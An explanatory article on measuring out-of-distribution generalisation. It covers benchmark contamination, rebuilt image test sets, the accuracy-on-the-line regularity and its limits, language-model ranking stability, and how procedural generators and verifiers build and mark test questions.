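# Testing out-of-distribution generalisation with procedurally generated and metamorphic benchmarks

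## Fixed test sets and generated ones

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a machine-learning system's ability to perform well on inputs that differ in kind from those it learned from. Most published scores for AI systems come from fixed test sets, which are lists of questions written once and given to every system. These scores do not directly show how a system will perform when questions are longer, take another form or use different words. To find out, researchers use programs that can generate any number of tests. In a procedurally generated benchmark, the program writes new questions and their answers. In a metamorphic test, it alters an existing question in a controlled way, and the tester checks whether the system's answers to the two versions are consistent.

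### What a test score estimates

A test score uses a sample of questions to estimate a system's accuracy on a distribution, which is the set of possible inputs together with how often each occurs. If the system would answer a share p of the whole distribution correctly, and the testers draw n questions from it independently, the score estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. This calculation holds only for the distribution that supplied the questions. Another 10,000 questions from the same source would reduce the standard error but would not measure accuracy on inputs from elsewhere.

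*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on generalisation in natural language processing. For decades, researchers in that field collected one body of data and split it at random into a training part and a test part. Both parts come from the same distribution, so the test is in-distribution. It measures the generalisation gap (performance on training examples minus performance on unseen ones) only for unseen examples of the same kind. Scores on such tests rose quickly. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. But the review cites many studies in which systems with excellent scores on random splits failed on longer sequences, new combinations of familiar elements, or slightly different formulations of the same problem.

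The formula's second condition is that the system has not seen the questions before. This condition fails when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, in which GPT-4 reproduced a missing answer option word for word 57% of the time. This means GPT-4 had very probably seen the exam during training.

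Reworded copies of test questions are harder to find than exact ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that differ from a test question in wording but share its logic, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test question. In two collections of programming tasks, they found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

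In another experiment, they trained models on such duplicates at roughly the rate they had estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000. Accuracy on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, rose by 10 to 11 points on questions that had no duplicate in the added data. Across their experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, although the comparison for MuSR is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test. Keeping half of a test set secret therefore protects less than it seems to if material resembling the other half is in circulation.

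### Five ways for the inputs to change

Inputs can differ in several ways that call for different tests. For example, a system might have learned addition from sums of two numbers with one to three digits each. The table lists five ways a tester could change those inputs.

| Change | Test question | Relation to the training sums |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same range | 417 + 268 | A pair that happened not to occur |
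| New frequencies | 454 + 545 | A familiar kind of sum, but a rare case becomes the usual one |
| Greater size | 52,907,416 + 8,330,295 | More digits than any training sum |
| New structure | (417 + (20 + 6)) + 268 | Brackets, which never occurred |
| New wording | Ann has 417 stamps and buys 268 more. How many has she now? | A familiar sum in the form of a story |

The rules of addition are the same in every row. The distribution of inputs, p(x), may change, but p(y|x), the distribution of correct answers y given an input x, does not. Hupkes and colleagues call this covariate shift, a term from statistics. They contrast it with cases in which the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

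The mildest test uses new questions drawn from the same range as the training questions, and even then the tester has to make sure they are new. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that generates school mathematics questions, two million for training in each category. Each test question had at most a one in 100 million chance of being generated on any one draw, so at most 2% of the test questions should have appeared in training. Their best model, a transformer (the design behind current language models), correctly answered 76% of these questions and 50% of questions from beyond the training range. The two averages cover different mixes of question types, so the 26-point gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy fell outside the range.

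Changing how often each kind of question appears in a test can change a model's score, even if every kind is familiar. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on addition and traced many errors to columns whose digits add up to exactly 9 or 10, where the models carried a one when they should not have or failed to carry one when they should have. The errors looked largely random and independent of one another. If each such column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Two random 20-digit numbers contain about four such columns, so if p were 1%, for illustration, accuracy would be about 96%. If the tester picked only sums in which all 20 columns are of this kind, accuracy would fall to 82%, even though the numbers are the same length.

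Saxton and colleagues trained their models on sums of up to ten random integers. These could include 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, but random sampling would almost never produce it. The models gave correct answers for sums of up to six ones but answered 6 for seven ones, even though they could add seven much larger, mixed numbers. The researchers had no good explanation for this failure.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) use "density generalisation" to mean success when frequencies change, and "support generalisation" to mean success on inputs outside the training range.

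Test problems most commonly leave the training range by being larger, either because the numbers are bigger or because there are more terms. The models that Saxton and colleagues trained did well on larger numbers than they had seen but failed completely on sums with more terms. Later work improved on these results. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) describes models that learned from sums of up to 40 digits and then added 100-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy, given a suitable data format and way of encoding each digit's position. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) claims success with more terms as well.

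General-purpose models did worse. Bie and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model without a code tool became significantly less accurate as the numbers grew. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before the model processes them. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better, since it usually wrote a short script to do the sum. How accuracy changes with length therefore depends on the whole system, including its tools. These figures are from 2025, and the models' makers have since released stronger ones.

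The nested sum is the simplest case of new structure. A system that can add two numbers can solve it if it works out the inner bracket first and keeps the result. Hupkes and colleagues define this ability, compositional generalisation, as systematically recombining previously learned elements to deal with new inputs. The transformer that Saxton and colleagues trained scored 90% or more on adding and subtracting several numbers, but only around 50% on expressions that mixed all four operations with brackets. Because those expressions were in its training data, the low score is evidence that nesting is hard, but it doesn't show how the model would have handled brackets it had never seen. To test that, the experimenter has to keep brackets out of training altogether.

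Even a small change in how a question is written can alter a model's answer. One model in the 2019 experiments correctly answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68 but gave 69 when the full stop was missing. Saxton and colleagues had not trained the models on varied phrasing and did not expect them to cope with it. They also point out that much of the difficulty of a word problem lies in translating the description into algebra. The story about Ann's stamps therefore adds a step to the sum, and a lower score on it could come from that step as well as from unfamiliar words. A cleaner test would compare Ann's stamps with a second story that contains the same sum.

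### Two kinds of test made by a program

A generator is a program that produces test questions, called instances, from a random seed and chosen settings, such as the number of digits. A second program, the verifier, checks whether an answer is correct. A tester can use them to run a same-range test, on new instances with the settings used in training, or an outside-range test, on instances with settings that never occurred in training. This technique, procedural generation, was developed in video games, where designers used it to build levels by program, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it for training and testing.

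Generated test sets are easier to control than fixed ones. In the generator that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes, seed and difficulty are both inputs to the script, and changing one integer extends a test to a harder level. One of its series runs from multiplying single digits to multiplying 15-digit numbers. A fixed test set can't be adjusted this way, and once the best models answer nearly all of it correctly, it no longer distinguishes between them. However, generated questions use a narrower range of language. Saxton and colleagues acknowledged that questions written by many people would have brought more variety of phrasing and problem type, but such questions are hard to collect and check in large numbers. A common compromise is the template, an ordinary question with its names and numbers replaced by variables, plus rules that keep it solvable. For example, the stamp question becomes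 a template when "Ann", 417 and 268 are replaced by variables.

Generators need questions whose answers a program can work out. Metamorphic testing comes from software testing and was meant for programs whose correct output is hard to state, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is hard to check that a route through a large network is the shortest, but if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester runs the program both ways and compares the results. A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind, which states how outputs must be related when inputs are related in a given way.

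For addition, an obvious relation is that 417 + 268 and 268 + 417 must give the same result. A tester can check this without knowing that the sum is 685. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but a system that gives 675 both times still passes. The test is of little use for addition, because any computer can supply the answer. It is more useful for tasks that no program can mark, and for changes of wording, where a tester can be sure that two questions mean the same thing without being sure of the answer to either.

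### What counts as new for a model with unknown training data

In the addition example, the training range was known to be two numbers of one to three digits each. For a model that has learned from much of the internet, nobody outside the developer can determine that range. Voigt and colleagues conclude that measuring how far out-of-distribution a test question is is impossible without access to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues found the problem to be widespread in the literature. They use the label "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without verifying it, in some cases because the researchers had no access to the training data.

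A generator solves part of this problem by producing new questions. There are about 10¹²⁰ pairs of 60-digit numbers, so a random pair is almost certainly absent from the model's training data. But developers can run generators too, so that data may include a million other 60-digit additions. A new question therefore doesn't establish that its distribution is new to the model.

A decline in a closed model's scores can mean that the test has left the training range, that the task has become harder, or both. Under the formula for carrying errors, (1−p)ⁿ, accuracy falls with length even for a model trained on sums of every length, because longer sums offer more chances for error.

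Some researchers get round the problem by training small models themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain practically no typing errors. The experimenters then insert typing errors into a chosen percentage of the words, so they know both what is new and how much of it there is, but only for a toy model. Others keep to models with public training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, uses measured overlap with the training data of open-source models as evidence that its test material is out-of-distribution. For closed models, it relies on an argument from assumptions.

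Developers can be mistaken about what their data contain. The Olmo team had filtered its data against test questions and reported results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. But Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word, in one of the team's training datasets. The team has since corrected the error.

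## Whether a fixed test score predicts the score after the inputs change

A fixed test score can carry over to changed inputs in two ways. The level carries over if a model that scored 90% on the fixed test also scores about 90% on the new inputs. The order carries over if the better of two models on the fixed test is still better on the new inputs, even if both scores have fallen. A hospital estimating how many scans a system will misread needs the level to carry over, while someone choosing between two systems needs only the order. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers have trained thousands of models on the same data and tested them on the same changed inputs.

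### Rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are widely used collections of labelled photographs, with ten and a thousand classes of object respectively. By 2018 researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade. They routinely tried many versions of a model and kept the one with the best test score, so a high score might have reflected a good fit to those particular images more than an ability to recognise objects. This is called adaptive overfitting.

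*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set and found that a broad range of models lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on it. A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), rebuilt the test sets for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It drew new photographs from the same sources as the originals (for ImageNet, Flickr uploads from a similar period) and repeated the original labelling procedures. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

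Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a more lenient ImageNet measure, which counts a model as correct if the right label is among its five best guesses, the best model lost 6 points, equal to roughly five years of progress in the field.

The models' ranking hardly changed on the new tests. The top model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one and the fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new test. Most other models moved by no more than two places. New accuracy was close to a linear function of old accuracy, at about 1.11 times the old figure minus 20.2 points on ImageNet and 1.69 times the old figure minus 72.7 points on CIFAR-10. Since both slopes are greater than 1, each extra point on the old test corresponded to more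 than one extra point on the new one.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let L be a model's error rate, S and S′ the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the distributions behind them. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

L(S) − L(D) measures the effect of adapting to the old test images, L(D) − L(D′) measures the effect of a difference between the distributions, and L(D′) − L(S′) is sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence, so it can't explain an 11-point drop. Later models, which had gone through more rounds of tuning, gained more on the new images, whereas adaptation should have made their gains shrink. The researchers could not rule out an adaptation effect that lowered every model's score by the same number of points, but they concluded that the main cause was a difference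 between the distributions.

They also showed how small that difference could be. The labelling procedure gives each photograph a selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agree that it shows the named object. From one pool of correctly labelled photographs, they built three ImageNet test sets with different average selection frequencies. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set averaging 0.73, 3.2 points lower on the set averaging 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on the set averaging 0.93. This 14-point spread matched the accuracy gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding the oldest designs.

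The main ImageNet comparison used the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73 because the original images' average was similar, at 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the new images were nevertheless harder. Only about ten annotators had judged each photograph, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for clarity, whereas the Flickr pool contained many unclear ones. A Flickr photograph with a measured frequency of 75% was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency to be an unclear image whose measured frequency was too high by chance.

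Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will also land heads every time and pass as a match, though further flips would show that it is fair. In their simplified model of the selection process, the new test set mixes images as clear as the originals with images as unclear as the raw pool. The first group's share is n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of annotators and α and β describe the pool. With ten annotators and α = β = 2, values chosen for illustration, 29% of the test images in effect come from the raw pool.

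Forty annotators then judged each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new images meant to match them. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from harder images that were unintentionally included when replicating the original test. The same bias can affect any new test matched to an old one on a noisy measure of difficulty.

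### Accuracy on the line

A rebuilt test set changes the inputs only slightly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under larger changes, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of distributions, they trained models of many designs on data from one distribution, tested every model on unseen data from both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

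The points fell most nearly on a straight line after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and the probit reverses this, turning a probability into a value of z. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a straight line in ordinary percentages would have to run out of room. The fitted relationship is

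Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b.

Suppose the slope a is 1 and the intercept b is −0.5. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a probit of 1.28, which the shift reduces to 0.78, giving an accuracy of Φ(0.78), or about 78%. For a model with 95% accuracy, the probit falls from 1.64 to 1.14 and the accuracy falls to about 87%. The ranking is unchanged, but both accuracies are lower and the gap between them has grown from 5 points to 9. A model with 99% accuracy would lose only about 2 points. Better models lose fewer points here even though the shift lowers every model's probit by the same amount, so a smaller drop in points is not evidence of a special ability to cope with change.

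Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model that produces such a line. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², overall accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). When μ and σ change between tests, plotting each classifier's new accuracy against its old accuracy on the probit scale gives a straight line. Its slope is √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and its intercept is (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), where subscripts 1 and 2 mark the old and new tests. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this model as the true explanation, but it does show that the line requires a single ranking of skill to apply to both tests.

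Miller and colleagues found that a straight line fit the results closely for several kinds of input change. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in probit-transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Changed test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, photographs from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
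| CIFAR-10 | Same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects, for estimating their position | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, nearest-neighbour methods and random forests fell on the same line as the neural networks. Training on as little as 1% of the data, stopping early or changing a model's size moved it along the line but not off it. Within these experiments, improving a model's ordinary test score therefore led to a predictable improvement on the changed inputs.

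Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test whether models can detect tumours, was a clear exception. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. The variation remained after the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. The line also fit poorly for CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise of equal strength in every direction, where R² was 0.44.

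Models pretrained on other data sometimes followed a different line. ImageNet classifiers applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lost less accuracy between the old and rebuilt tests than models trained on CIFAR-10. After further training on CIFAR-10, ImageNet models joined the usual line. But on the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on a different line even after further training.

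To explain when a line appears, Miller and colleagues use a small mathematical example with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs x are points in d dimensions, normally distributed around μy with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with direction θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), so the probit of that accuracy is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖).

The shift shrinks or stretches the class centre by a factor α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. After it, the classifier's probit is

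(α/γ) · [old probit] + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it. The last term is therefore small, of order 1/√d, so all the classifiers lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

The example also shows how the linear relationship can fail. If an adversary chooses Δ after seeing the models, the last term need not be small. A model trained on extra data that contains information about Δ can score above the line. The line can also disappear if the shift changes the spread of the data by different factors in different directions. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction by giving the noise on the CIFAR-10 photographs the same pattern of variation as the photographs, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The example is still far simpler than real images. For instance, its line has no intercept, while the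 lines fitted to real data have one.

### Effective robustness and agreement between models

Since a better in-distribution score usually brings a better OOD score along these lines, the OOD score alone doesn't show whether a training method has made a model more robust. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020, effective robustness, that takes out the expected part. It is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy:

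effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b).

Relative to the line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5, a model that scores 90% in-distribution and 82% OOD has an effective robustness of about +4 points. A model that scores 95% and 85% has about −2 points, although it is more accurate on both tests. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which many methods intended to make models robust, such as training on deliberately distorted images, failed to lift models above the line on several natural shifts.

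A worse model can also have high effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses can put the result above the line. Replacing half the answers of the model that scored 90% in-distribution and 78% OOD with guesses among ten classes lowers its scores to 50% and 44%. The line predicts 31% OOD for a model that scores 50% in-distribution, so the mixture has an effective robustness of 13 points despite being less accurate on both tests. A report of effective robustness therefore needs to include both accuracies.

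Fitting the line normally requires correct answers for the changed inputs, which may be expensive to obtain. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the line without them, using how often each pair of models gives the same answer in-distribution and OOD. When accuracy followed a line on the probit scale, agreement between neural networks did too, and the two lines had nearly equal slopes and intercepts.

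A tester can therefore collect several models' answers to unlabelled new inputs and check whether the models' agreement on them is linearly related to their agreement on the original inputs. If it is, the tester can use that line to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its known in-distribution accuracy. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274 on a probit scale, against 0.946 and −0.309 for the accuracy line. For a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line predicts about 71% OOD accuracy and the accuracy line about 69%. Baek and colleagues report an average error of 2 points or less on the datasets where agreement followed a line.

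A tester can also see, without labels, when the method is likely to fail. On Camelyon17, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so agreement alone would have shown that there was no reliable line. However, the matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues know of no prior reason why agreement should track accuracy in this way. Two models can agree because they are making the same mistake, so the estimate depends on an observed pattern that a new kind of shift could break.

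### Shifts that the benchmarks leave out

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model in its training data but stops helping elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such a model could miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated. If models often relied on cues like this, one might expect some in-distribution gains to come with losses elsewhere. The straight lines had seemed to be evidence that such trade-offs were rare.

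In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute that reading. They argue that many OOD datasets change the inputs without changing misleading correlations in a way that hurts models relying on them, so these models do well on both tests. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to expose such reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise outside the training distribution.

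In an invented example, one model examines the lungs and is right 80% of the time in every hospital. Another detects only the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung. In the training hospital, the tube is visible in 90% of collapsed lungs and 10% of healthy ones, so the tube model is right 90% of the time. In a second hospital, the figures are 85% and 15%, and it is right 85% of the time. The second hospital counts as out-of-distribution, but the tube model still scores higher than the lung model there. Among untreated patients, half of whom have a collapsed lung, the tube model classifies everyone as healthy and is right only 50% of the time. A benchmark made only of hospitals like the second would preserve the training ranking and miss this failure.

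Salaudeen and colleagues audited the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, the two main benchmark suites for this kind of generalisation, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend choosing datasets that don't. This is sensible for testing whether a training method removes reliance on misleading cues, but datasets chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often harmful shifts occur in practice, because the selection excludes cases where the line holds.

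A positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy across a whole dataset may also hide subsets where the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to look for such subsets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then used optimisation to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They chose the subset using one group of models and tested it on another, so a chance pattern in the first group should not have appeared in the second.

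The largest reversed subset was in chest X-rays, where models had to decide whether an image showed any of a set of conditions. The correlation between the models' in-distribution and OOD accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 OOD images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77%. For wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about 16%. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset contained only about 6% of the images.

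A new model can do worse than the old one on most of the images and still have a higher average score. Suppose the old model scores 76% on the larger group of X-rays and 40% on the remaining 23%, while the new model scores 74% and 70% on the same two groups. The overall score rises from about 68% to 73% because the large gain on the smaller group outweighs the small loss on the larger one. A tester who sees only the average would recommend the new model for everyone.

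The team checked some simpler explanations. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone did not produce the reversals. The effect weakened but remained when the team chose the subset using models from different design families than the models they tested on it.

The evidence that the subsets form meaningful groups is less consistent across datasets. The chest X-rays came with patient records, and the selected images differed significantly from the rest in patients' sex and race and in some diagnoses. For example, one category of lung-lining disorder had a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall. Most of the other datasets lacked such records, so the researchers relied on the overlap between the images found by independent searches for subsets of different sizes. They also had AI models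 describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

OODSelect searches for the worst case, so its results show that harmful subsets exist in these datasets but not how often a user would encounter one. In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues call the positive correlation "often an artifact" of mixing unlike examples, but in the version published at NeurIPS they say only that it "can be" one. They also tested models that link images and text and had not been trained for these particular tasks, and the correlations for those models stayed positive on the selected subsets, at 0.62 or above. They caution against calling this robustness, because neither test set was in-distribution for these models, or perhaps both were, if the models' makers trained on the public datasets.

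Errors in the training data can also reverse the order. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are details with no bearing on the right answer, can make the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy negative. For example, a model that has to fit a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" must use some incidental detail, because nothing about the animal supports the label. Relying on that detail may do little harm on similar photographs but much more where the detail is common. They prove that a linear classifier's OOD error must be large under certain conditions on the noise and nuisance features, and they observe the reversal in synthetic and real datasets. Collecting more data of the same kind did not remove the reversal and sometimes made it worse.

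These objections don't refute the 2019 and 2021 measurements, but they limit what one can infer from them. Among models trained on the same data, the ranking on a fixed test predicted very well the ranking on a rebuilt test and under several natural changes of time, place or source. It is not a definite guide to performance after a change that breaks a cue the models rely on, or on a subgroup whose results are hidden in the average. The scores themselves stayed the same in almost none of these cases. A tester could still predict a model's new score from a line fitted to other models' results on the same shift, but this requires someone to have already tested on the changed inputs or at least collected answers to them.

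### Language models

Unlike the models in these experiments, language models differ in their training data, so contamination can raise each model's score on the fixed test by a different amount. The test can then rank the models wrongly as well as overstate their scores.

GSM1k tests for this with the same approach as the rebuilt ImageNet. The original, GSM8K, is a set of school arithmetic word problems that developers have used heavily since 2021. In 2024 Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, without help from language models, and described the results in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Putting new names and numbers into the old questions, as GSM-Symbolic does, is an easier way to get a new test set, but it keeps the original problems' structure.

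The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13 points in the first version of the study and 8 points in the final version. Several model families lost accuracy at almost every size, while many of the strongest models at the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to show larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This correlation is consistent with some models having partly memorised GSM8K, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

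Small drops in this comparison mean little. For a model with 80% accuracy on both tests, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of 3 points could be chance. Slightly harder questions would also lower some models' scores more than others. On a probit line with slope 1 and intercept −0.1, a model at 90% loses about 2 points and a model at 60% loses about 4, even without memorisation. Chance and question difficulty are less likely to explain a drop of 8 points in one model when another of similar strength has no drop. A drop of 8 points is also enough to reverse the order of two models that were 5 points apart on the old test.

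Zhang, Da and colleagues still found that all the models could solve many problems they had never seen, so the old scores were not a product of memory alone. The size of the drop varied between models, whereas the image classifiers had all lost nearly the same amount.

Rewording the questions gives results closer to those of the rebuilt image tests. For the 2025 paper *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Riccardo Lunardi and colleagues used a program to paraphrase every question in six common benchmarks, then tested 34 language models on the paraphrases. The models' scores fell significantly, but their ranking stayed relatively stable. Scores may have fallen because some models knew the original wording, because some are sensitive to phrasing in general, or because some paraphrases were less clear than the originals. The stable ranking does not rule out unclear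 paraphrases, since these would lower most models' scores together and leave the ranking largely intact.

The order is much less stable from one benchmark to another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt compared the rankings of 61 models across 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the models as released, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.51, which corresponds to agreement on about 75% of pairs if there are no ties.

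One possible reason is that some models' earlier training prepared them better for the benchmarks. A developer may have trained one model on many multiple-choice exams and another on few, so a science test partly measures practice with exams. To reduce this difference, the researchers trained every model on the same example questions from each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. Average tau rose to 0.74, or agreement on about 87% of pairs.

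Much of the disagreement between the original rankings was therefore due to unequal preparation. The extra training also brings language models closer to the conditions under which the image classifiers kept their order, since all the models in a comparison have learned from the same task data. The new rankings measure how well each model does after this training. The original rankings, which agree less, are the relevant ones for someone who will use a model as released, on a task it may or may not have been trained for. Outsiders can apply the method only to models they can train further.

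## How a generator makes questions and checks answers

A generator's design determines which questions can appear in a test, how often each kind appears, and which answers count as correct. A fault in the design can make the model under test look weaker or stronger than it is.

### From a seed to a marked answer

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) describe 400 generators that they wrote by hand for training language models. They define each one as a triple (I, P, R). The input template I is a text with blanks, the problem generator P is a program that draws random values for the blanks, and the verifier R gives each reply a numerical reward. A whole number d, starting at 0, sets the difficulty. At level d, P draws a set of parameters p, which determine both the question's text and its verifier.

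One of the 400 generators is a program that produces questions in which the model must sort a list of numbers. Each run of the program starts with a seed, the number from which the computer calculates its "random" draws. The same program with the same seed produces the same list, so a tester can publish the program and the seed instead of the questions. At level d, the list has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, which gives 3 at level 0, about 8 at level 10, 20 at level 20 and 52 at level 30. A sampler then draws the numbers.

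Many generators then check the draw against constraints. Sorting needs no such check because every list can be sorted, but a program that places separate rectangles on a grid has to discard any draw in which they overlap and try again. Next, a solver computes the correct answer. For the sorting task, an ordinary sorting routine is enough. The program then renders the parameters as text or an image to show the model. For the sorting task, it inserts the numbers into the template, which also includes an instruction to reply with a single line of numbers separated by spaces.

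The verifier gives −1 for a reply it can't parse as a list and −0.5 for a list of the wrong length. Otherwise the reward is (x/N)¹⁰, where N is the length and x is the number of positions that match the sorted list. If a model sorts ten different numbers but swaps two of them, it gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Partial credit gives a training program more information than a pass or fail, but a test would normally count only a reward of 1 as correct.

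### Solving the problem or starting from the answer

The sorting generator makes a problem first and solves it afterwards. Zeng and colleagues do the same with many tasks from programming competitions. One task is to count the orderings of the numbers 1 to N that satisfy two conditions, and the verifier finds the count with the algorithm that solves the original competition problem. This method works only if a program can solve every instance in a reasonable time, and a bug in the solver puts wrong answers in the answer key.

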